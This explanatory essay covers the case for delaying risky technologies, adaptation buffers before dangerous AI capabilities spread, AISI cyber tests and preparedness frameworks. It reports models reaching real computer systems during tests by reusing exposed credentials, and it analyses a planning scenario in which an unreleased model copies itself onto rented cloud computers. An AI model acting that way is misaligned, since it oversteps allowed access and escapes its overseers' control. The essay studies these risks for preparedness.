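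Precautions that work are also easy to forget. If the Cambridge rules on recombinant DNA ever prevented an accident, nobody would know. Successes are sometimes recorded, though. Five of the studies in the 2013 volume describe the benefits of a quick response, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk.

The number of false alarms matters less than how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed threat. The swine flu programme and the lawsuits that followed cost American authorities more than $200 million. The influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country $7 billion. In money alone, the programme would have broken even with about a one in thirty chance of preventing another pandemic like that. The government still may not have chosen the best available response, since a cheaper or safer one might have protected people just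 as well.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose, for example, that people could use a new technology for two periods and care equally about both. With probability 0.8 the technology is good and brings a benefit of 10 per period. Otherwise it is bad and does harm worth 30 per period. On average, a period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

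| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deploy now and withdraw after one period if it is bad | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Waiting and learning the truth is worth 4 more than deploying with no way back. Waiting gives up the average gain of 2 from the first period, but learning the truth removes a one in five chance of losing 30 in the second, which is worth 6. If people learn nothing, waiting just loses the 2. Anyone who recommends a delay should therefore be able to explain what people will learn during it, and how.

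Different numbers can reverse the ranking. If the technology is more than about 86% likely to be good, deploying it immediately is better than waiting, even if deployment is irreversible. But waiting is better than irreversible deployment even with imperfect tests during the wait, as long as they never reject a good technology and would detect a bad one more than a third of the time.

Deployment that people can withdraw scores best in the table. Waiting would be better, though, if a bad technology would do harm worth more than 40 before anyone withdrew it, or if the attempt to withdraw it had more than a one in three chance of failing. A company can switch off its own model, for example, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

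### Three models of when to hold back

Economists have built on this reasoning to ask how fast a society should adopt AI. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about how people learn of a danger.

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become by then. People learn only by waiting, since every quiet year makes them a little more confident that no disaster is coming. If the damage would exceed the benefits, a sector should switch when

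αN − O > μλη × [O/(r − g) + (δ − α)N/(r − h)]

The left side is the extra output per year from switching. O and N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which gives up the old technology's future output and suffers damage, δ, that exceeds what the new one produces. The discount rate is r, and the two technologies grow at rates g and h. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors can switch, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

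To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. They also assume that half of the affected sectors get stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, because years without a disaster are only weak evidence that none is coming. Twenty such years lower the probability from 20% to about 8%.

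They find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. When they raised its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption took almost 60 years. This is because a more capable technology does more damage if things go wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. The result holds only when the damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

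Private firms in this model would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this, if the government knew enough to set the right rates. More simply, the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

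Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the inputs behind the 40-year figure are hugely uncertain, so it is not a forecast. They also stress that faster adoption could be right if regulation can prevent misuse. They assume that people learn equally quickly whether or not anyone is using the technology.

Gans reverses that last assumption. In his two-period model, people discover harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If they can withdraw the technology, they should either deploy it fully or not at all. Full deployment can be right even when people expect it to do more harm than good in the first period, because of what they will learn. In the example above, a single period of use stops being worthwhile once the technology is more than 25% likely to be bad. But if use is the only way to learn, a trial period is worthwhile until that probability reaches 40%.

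Gans finds that when nobody can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. With the example's original numbers, and if the chance of noticing harm equals the share of people who use the technology, the best plan is to start with about two-thirds of the population. This plan is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for starting with everyone and 2 for starting with nobody.

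Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for products with direct effects, such as medicines, but can miss harms that depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. The sepsis tool that failed once hospitals used it is a real example of this problem.

But learning through use works only if people recognise the harm soon and can survive it. In Gans's model, full use reveals the truth by the end of the first period. With asbestos, more than eighty years passed between the start of large-scale mining and general agreement that it caused mesothelioma. Gans also has familiar harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, but few people would want to learn through use whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

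People learn about a technology both by using it and by studying it over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it keeps a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly how much risk it is willing to take.

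Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the policy that does best in the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and chooses its own pace. If even a risk-loving firm goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something important soon, and society gains from its caution. Among the policies that do equally well in the worst case, this one gives the regulator the least reason to change its mind later.

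A tax alone would be less reliable than a fixed cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, describe a firm that becomes slightly more optimistic after each step that does not end in disaster. It stays just confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. The harm to society could be unlimited, and a fixed cap prevents this.

The speed limit works only if a regulator can measure how far the firm has scaled up and stop it from going further. The model also includes only one firm, so no competitor or foreign country can overtake it while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them, which are also the hard questions for current proposals to pace frontier AI.

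They add that the best-known call for delay, a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, looks premature in hindsight. Writing in June 2026, they judged that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The second point is evidence for learning by doing. The first is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good outcome does not show that the risk was worth taking. In the worked example, the technology turns out well four times out of five, but waiting is still better than deploying it irreversibly.

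### Delaying a technology or delaying safeguards

In these models, "waiting" means holding back a technology. In political debate, it often means letting the technology spread as fast as its makers like while the government waits for better evidence before responding. Option value gives less support to this second kind of delay, because holding back a technology usually keeps a choice open, while delaying a safeguard can close one off, particularly if the safeguard takes years to put in place, as a switch to new cryptography does.

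There is still a serious case for governments to wait. Like technologies, laws can become entrenched, and a law written too early may address the wrong danger. The prospect of new rules can also discourage useful work. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. When a response is expensive and hard to undo, and good evidence will arrive soon, the worked example applies to the response as much as to the technology.

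This case is much weaker when the response is cheap and reversible. Suppose the technology in the example is already in use and cannot be withdrawn, and that people could build a safeguard that takes one period to finish and then halves the harm. If they wait a period to find out whether they need it, they will finish too late. If they start at once, they have a one in five chance of preventing harm worth 15, so the safeguard is worth building at any cost below 3, even though there is a four in five chance that they won't need it.

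Some preparation also makes waiting more useful, because it produces evidence. Deane wrote in 1898 that only reliable comparisons of death rates could prove the harm from dusty trades. Collecting death rates for asbestos workers would have cost little and could have been done without closing any factories. The first proper health study of these workers, published in 1930, found that 66% of those employed for 20 years or more had asbestosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In early 2020 Britain had too little testing to show how far the virus had spread, so ministers were waiting for information that nobody could collect.

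Slowing a technology and building safeguards can also work together. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cover research and new institutions that make a dangerous technology safe over time, and they assume this work gets harder as the technology grows. Slower scaling then also gives people time to finish it. The extension implies that a pause is worth less if nobody uses it to build safeguards.

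Preparation has drawbacks. It can give false comfort. In Britain, the Inquiry found that a widespread belief that the country was ready for a pandemic had led officials to underestimate the threat. Preparation is also of little help against a harm that no safeguard could contain, because the only protection then is to hold back the technology itself.

The swine flu programme of 1976 shows why the difference between preparing and acting can matter. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a strain that resembled the deadly influenza of 1918. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

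About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. The syndrome affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. The government paid $83 million in compensation. If it had stored the vaccine instead, it would still have paid to make it, but nobody would have suffered side effects from a vaccine they turned out not to need.

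By some accounts, David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, considered a stockpile but rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long. That had happened in the 1957 pandemic, when health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began. A stockpile is useful only if people can distribute it between the first clear warning and the harm. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the corresponding interval for dangerous AI capabilities an adaptation buffer.

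## How much time is there to prepare before a dangerous capability spreads?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner expects restrictions on dangerous AI to hold only for a while. She wants societies to use that time, the adaptation buffer, to reduce the harm a capability can do without changing the AI system itself. She offers this as an alternative to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI permanently away from criminals and terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the parameters of dangerous models and building safeguards into them. Toner shares their worry that criminals and terrorists could use AI to attack power grids or make biological weapons.

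### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

Training the best model costs more every year, but matching a given level of performance gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. Developers find more efficient methods, chips improve, and latecomers can train their models on the answers of stronger ones. Suppose that a model able to help a novice attack a power grid costs $100 million to train at first, and that this cost falls by a factor of five each year. After three years it would cost $800,000, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. They may get one sooner if any developer publishes the parameters of such a model, because they would then pay only to run it.

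Running costs also fall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared models on short hacking tasks. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks where both models succeeded every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek cost $0.28.

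Toner explains the problem for regulators by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Something similar happens with AI. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, as of August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were matching frontier performance within a year.

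### When the buffer opens and closes

The buffer opens when people can clearly foresee what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI, which can happen before any model has the full ability. Toner judged that the buffer for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had opened by the time OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help. The buffer closes when the capability is widely available, usually because an open-weight model has it. Some people get access before then. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers have also used illegal resellers of access to AI models.

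A defence will be ready in time if

F + L ≥ S + B

The buffer, or time available to prepare, is F + L, where F is how long before the first model with the capability people are warned, and L is the lag between that model and wide availability. Preparing takes S + B, where S is the time lost before work starts and B is the time needed to build the defence. If the lag is six months, the defence takes two years to build and a government needs three months to decide, somebody has to give a convincing warning 21 months before the capability exists.

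Toner's first way to lengthen the buffer is to increase L with limited, targeted restrictions. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only a few major technology companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability (IAPS, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*). Two months later, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already overtaken this approach. AISI's measurements the next month still showed a short lag. A few months may be enough to repair the worst flaws in widely used software, but not to rebuild the computer systems of a national health service.

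The second way is to increase F through better forecasts, including trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. But forecasting 21 months ahead is difficult. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over 21 months, task length would grow about sixfold at the first rate and about 22-fold at the second.

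### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. In July AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two groups use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the lag has grown again.

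Estimates for general ability tend to be shorter. Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. These figures may make open-weight models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. But some private testers run open-weight models through outside providers whose technical faults can lower the scores.

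For hacking, six months is a reasonable working estimate of the time to prepare. AISI's 2026 tests show how much can change in that time. The institute builds simulated company networks and records whether a model can take them over without human help. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the first network in the table, The Last Ones.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
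|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 |

No model had completed the test network The Last Ones before April. The Decoder compares the two versions of Mythos Preview on it, and AISI reported that the newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower. Both networks were small and poorly defended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, and OpenAI's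 two newest models beat it the first time they tried. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the median cost of a successful run at $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop of more than half from one model to the next.

Real companies may be harder to hack than Zero Energy was. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But safeguards give little protection once a model is open-weight, because users can remove them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind, one with similar hacking ability will appear around May or June 2027. AISI cautions that past lags may not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that began with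 Mythos Preview.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government first, then announced the findings on December 5. They withheld the details, including the names of the affected algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

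Three days earlier, the government had urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, if built, could break much of today's encryption. Eight technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The new methods use different mathematics from the old ones, so they also avoid the weaknesses that the AI models found.

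This defence was available because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had begun work on it a decade earlier. NIST asked cryptographers for proposals in 2016 and published the first three finished standards in August 2024. Researchers spent much of the intervening time trying to break one another's designs. In 2022 two of them, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, after it had survived several years of scrutiny. An agency that had to choose a standard within six months might well have picked SIKE.

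The standards work took nearly eight years, longer than any of the lags above. Installing a finished standard also takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. So even two rich companies that understand the danger may need almost seven months from the announcement to adopt an existing defence. Hospitals and local governments with old equipment will probably need longer. It is already too late to protect some secrets, because anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can decrypt them once a method becomes available.

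Nobody outside the companies and the governments they have briefed can tell how long this buffer will last, because the companies have not said when they made the discoveries. The lag figures help little, because they are measured from the release of a closed model and these models are still unreleased, which should give defenders extra time. The announcement may have shortened the buffer, since rival researchers now know there is something to find. Saying nothing would have been worse, however, because few organisations would bring forward an expensive switch without a reason.

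The withheld weaknesses concern the older cryptographic defence and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers that Anthropic had published on November 30. Lattices are the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, which are the newer defence. One of the papers describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that it does not break the US standards, but expects the attack to improve. NIST had prepared for that possibility by choosing backup methods that do not use lattices.

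The case supports Toner's argument that adaptation can work, but it also involved a good deal of luck, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers and the same preparation turned out to help against AI. Most of the other things that AI might put at risk have no finished replacement.

### Does slow adoption buy time?

If dangerous capabilities take years to have much effect, a lag of six months matters less. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. They argue that regulation and caution slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads the way a game-playing program learns from millions of lost games. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position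 in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied to the original essay with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argued that advanced AI would spread quickly, partly because professionals were already using chatbots for consequential work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

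The record in cybersecurity gives some support to both. In April 2026, Mythos Preview showed what AI could do, and over the following months software companies fixed flaws at a record rate. Yet *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had still not seen a matching rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, partly because of cheap and capable open-weight models. According to Martin, the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities. Criminals apparently also need time to adopt AI, but in this case it took them months rather than decades.

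Slow institutions can also make misuse worse, because most defenders work in institutions. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent's attempt fails, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network may lose access to patient records. Defences can also reach users too late. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

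So the more slowly organisations change, the more likely hospitals and water companies are to be unprepared when a new kind of cyberattack spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation is still close to Toner's. They want the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI to be resilience, the capacity of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

### Dangers that do not wait for a model to spread

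Toner acknowledges that the buffers may be too short. If someone discovered a technique that suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking, there would be almost no buffer. Several new threats might also arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict, and Toner writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case.

She also limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to new tools in the wrong hands but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer is the time a terrorist has to wait until a dangerous model is within reach, whereas a system that its developers could not correct or stop would be dangerous as soon as they ran it, even if nobody else had a copy.

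A milder version of this has already happened. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, as Martin recounts. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. These incidents fell well short of a loss of control, but the time open-weight models take to catch up could not have protected anyone from them. For risks at the frontier, Toner sees more promise in export controls on advanced chips. These could reduce the number of organisations able to build the enormous computing clusters that frontier training requires, though they cannot stop someone from running a small model in a basement.

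## What does being prepared consist of, and can it be measured?

An adaptation buffer helps only if people know what to do with the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to work that out. It compares controls on what AI systems can do, and on who can get them, to cutting carbon emissions, and compares adaptation to preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

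Bernardi and colleagues want both, but, like Toner, they expect controls to become less practical as AI gets cheaper to build. Controls also tend to block good uses along with bad ones. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and medical researchers.

### Where people can interrupt a harm

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps from an AI capability to the damage it does. Controls on AI systems act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a deceptive message tailored to them.

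| Step | What happens | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to the model | Release it in stages, and cut off customers who break the rules |
| Use | A criminal uses it to target the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: make staff contact details hard to find, and punish offenders |
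| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious messages, let very few people open the files |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones, and discourage experts from working for that state |

Punishment comes after the crime, but it counts as avoidance because the prospect of it deters some criminals. The remedy aimed at experts works because a buyer often can't build a weapon from documents alone and also needs people who know things that nobody wrote down.

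The effects of the three kinds of adaptation multiply. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 phishing attempts a year, one in 20 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly loss is 1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $1.25 million. But if AI makes phishing so cheap that criminals try ten times as often, the same measures leave a loss of $12.5 million, more than the original $10 million. Judging whether a society is prepared therefore requires knowing how large the threat is and how well each measure works, as well as which measures are in place.

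For this reason Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. A society identifies and assesses the risks, finds and compares possible responses, then puts some in place and measures whether they work. It uses the results in its next assessment.

The cycle can fail even when the danger is well known. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely known. Institutions may lack the money, skills or authority to act, or countries may fail to coordinate. Officials, companies and the public may also lack a shared understanding of what needs doing, which is one argument for public information campaigns. Measuring results is harder for AI than for smoking because AI often contributes to harm indirectly, which makes its part difficult to isolate.

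### Many measures, little testing

Bernardi and colleagues chose their examples to help people think of responses, and they don't claim that any particular one would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a longer list, sorted by what each measure does when a shock hits.

| Threat | Resist the shock | Keep functioning | Recover | Become less vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Detect outbreaks early, trace contacts, quarantine | Draw on stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics | Strengthen international biosecurity rules |
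| Cyberattack | Require a second proof of identity at login, fix flaws | Isolate infected systems and run backups | Restore data from copies kept offline | Report incidents so that others can learn |
| Fake media and manipulation | Teach people to judge AI-made content | Detect and label it quickly | Issue corrections | Make those responsible legally liable |

Most of these measures are older than today's AI, so institutions already know how to run a quarantine or restore a backup. But the evidence for the measures comes from attacks made without AI, which may have been slower, rarer or less skilful.

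The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Some are much further along than others. Organisations have well-developed procedures for responding to cyberattacks, for example, while tools that detect AI-generated content are still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most of these efforts work against harms from AI, and a measure that works in one country may fail in another with a different language or poorer public services. Researchers also still know too little about which AI risks are most likely or most serious, which makes it hard to decide what to test first.

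Lack of money is part of the reason. Everyone benefits from a more resilient society, so no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it. The UK AI Security Institute offered £4 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million resilience fund. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged a much larger sum than these funds, $25 billion, but technical work on resilience is only one of the causes it covers.

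Preparing one part of a society may achieve little if another part fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Some defences can also help attackers. For example, a tool that finds flaws in software is useful to people who fix them and people who exploit them.

### Scoring a country

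Even if nobody can yet test most of these measures against AI, it may be possible to count how many a country has. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from research on natural disasters and divides preparedness into three parts. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm worse, such as overstretched hospitals. Coping capacity is what a country can use immediately when something goes wrong, such as emergency services. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term work to reduce the risk, such as training more cybersecurity specialists. The framework uses indicators, which are things people can count or look up, to stand for each part.

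Gandhi and colleagues tested this on Australia, for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical attacks. One of their indicators of adaptive capacity is whether organisations follow good cybersecurity practice, and they found three measures of it. An international index placed Australia in its top tier, as a model for other countries. In a national survey, 70% of businesses reported taking measures to prevent attacks. But only 15% of government bodies met the cybersecurity practices required of them in 2024.

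A minister could cite the first figure to call Australia a world leader, and an opponent could cite the third to call it badly exposed. The figures cover different organisations and different standards, and Gandhi and colleagues did not combine them into a score. The 15% figure seems the most informative because it compares organisations' practices with a definite requirement, while "measures to prevent attacks" could mean almost anything.

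Other indicators were rougher. The number of Australian software developers on the website GitHub was a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, although most developers do not work in security. One entry for Australia's plan for responding to chemical and biological incidents was a grade of B− from the AI model Claude, which had compared the plan with a NATO standard.

The main difficulty was that Gandhi and colleagues had not defined adequate preparation or collected the same data for other countries, so they had no baseline. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but nobody knows how many beds would be enough for an attack that AI had made possible. Gandhi and colleagues made modest suggestions, such as larger medical stockpiles, better government cybersecurity and screening of DNA orders, which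 Australia did not require.

Validating an indicator would mean showing that countries that score well on it suffer less from AI-related shocks. That requires a record of shocks to compare, which does not yet exist for the worst ones. In the meantime, a good score could give false comfort, as Britain's confidence in its readiness did before Covid.

### Scoring a company

Companies also affect how well a society copes, because they decide how much their AI agents may do without approval and how easily a customer can stop one. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, adapted the country framework to companies. They chose 16 indicators and applied them to 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched the documents for 306 keywords and kept the 142 passages they judged relevant.

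Microsoft did best where making society safer also helps sell products, as with identity checks for agents and security software. Simons and colleagues found fewer firm commitments in areas where they might cost the company money or limit its freedom: emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed, public reporting of incidents, and limits set in advance on agents' capabilities. Yet such limits and other risk thresholds accounted for 25 of the 142 passages, more than any other indicator, so simply counting passages would have made one of the weaker areas look like the strongest.

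The method measures what a company discloses, so it cannot show whether Microsoft keeps its promises or has safeguards it does not describe. Simons and colleagues have not yet tested whether two people reading the same documents would reach the same ratings, or whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

### Planning for functions instead of scenarios

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking threats according to likelihood and impact. This works badly when nobody can estimate the likelihood, and it can leave a country prepared for the wrong form of a threat it correctly identified. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of pandemic influenza, which headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The plans did not allow for spread by people without symptoms,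 which was a defining feature of Covid.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend planning for functions that would be useful in many crises, such as detecting a problem, communicating with other governments or containing a system. Defence planners have long worked this way. Planners using this method describe each function as an action and a target, for example "contain" and "computing infrastructure", and then check it against a varied set of scenarios.

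They chose four types of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each type they picked three features with two options each, which gives eight combinations. A cyberattack, for instance, may be intended or accidental, the AI behind it may be held by a few actors or many, and that AI may act alone or wait for human approval. They wanted to avoid a lopsided set like the one American planners used in the 2000s, in which 12 of 15 scenarios were about terrorism.

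One of their examples shows how the rating works. A model that its developer has not yet released copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and the function under review is cutting it off from them. Raters divide the scenario into moments and ask three questions at each one:

1. Does the situation call for this function yet?
2. Would a well-meaning government know that it should act, and agree to?
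3. Could the action reach its target?

Suppose nobody has noticed on the first day, so the answer to the second question is no. On the third day a cloud company raises the alarm, and all three answers become yes. The raters judge how much the cut-off would help at that moment, whether the response would fail without it, and what damage it would do to others, such as customers who share the same computers. Finally, they ask whether a competent government could improvise the cut-off before the situation got worse. If officials would first have to pass a law, or find out whom to call at the cloud company, they need to arrange the cut-off in advance.

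Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 functions on their list and judged that governments could not reliably improvise 12 of the 13. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62%) and narrowest for cyberattacks (36%), because existing institutions can handle part of a cyberattack.

Two functions ranked near the top under almost every method of setting priorities: getting the right institutions to act, and acting jointly with other countries. If this finding holds up, governments could start with these before they agree on which AI danger is most likely. As a cheap first step, a government could name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check whether that agency has working contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and foreign regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a London policy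 institute, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid, though it would have been better to have them beforehand.

These results are provisional because they rest on the research team's own ratings, with no more than two raters per function. Ratings of how well something would work are informed guesses when no government has done it before. The method also shows only what a government would need. Finding out what each government has is a separate task, closer to what Gandhi and colleagues attempted for Australia.

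Britain already does something similar for emergencies in general. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, and for the first time a red team, a group whose job is to find weaknesses, challenged the work. The assessment was not about an AI emergency, but Mengesha and colleagues would like to add AI scenarios to it, because Britain's risk register lists AI as a slow pressure on society and so makes little provision for a sudden crisis.

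### Can anyone prepare for a loss of control?

Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control in their framework but left it out because researchers had not defined it clearly enough to measure. Mengesha and colleagues' ratings suggest that in some of their loss-of-control scenarios, a government would need as many as 12 of the 13 rated functions at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each function worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only about 28% of the time. For all 12 to work 90% of the time, each would have to work more than 99% of the time. A country that had done most of the preparation might therefore be little safer than one that had done none, although a partial response could still limit the damage.

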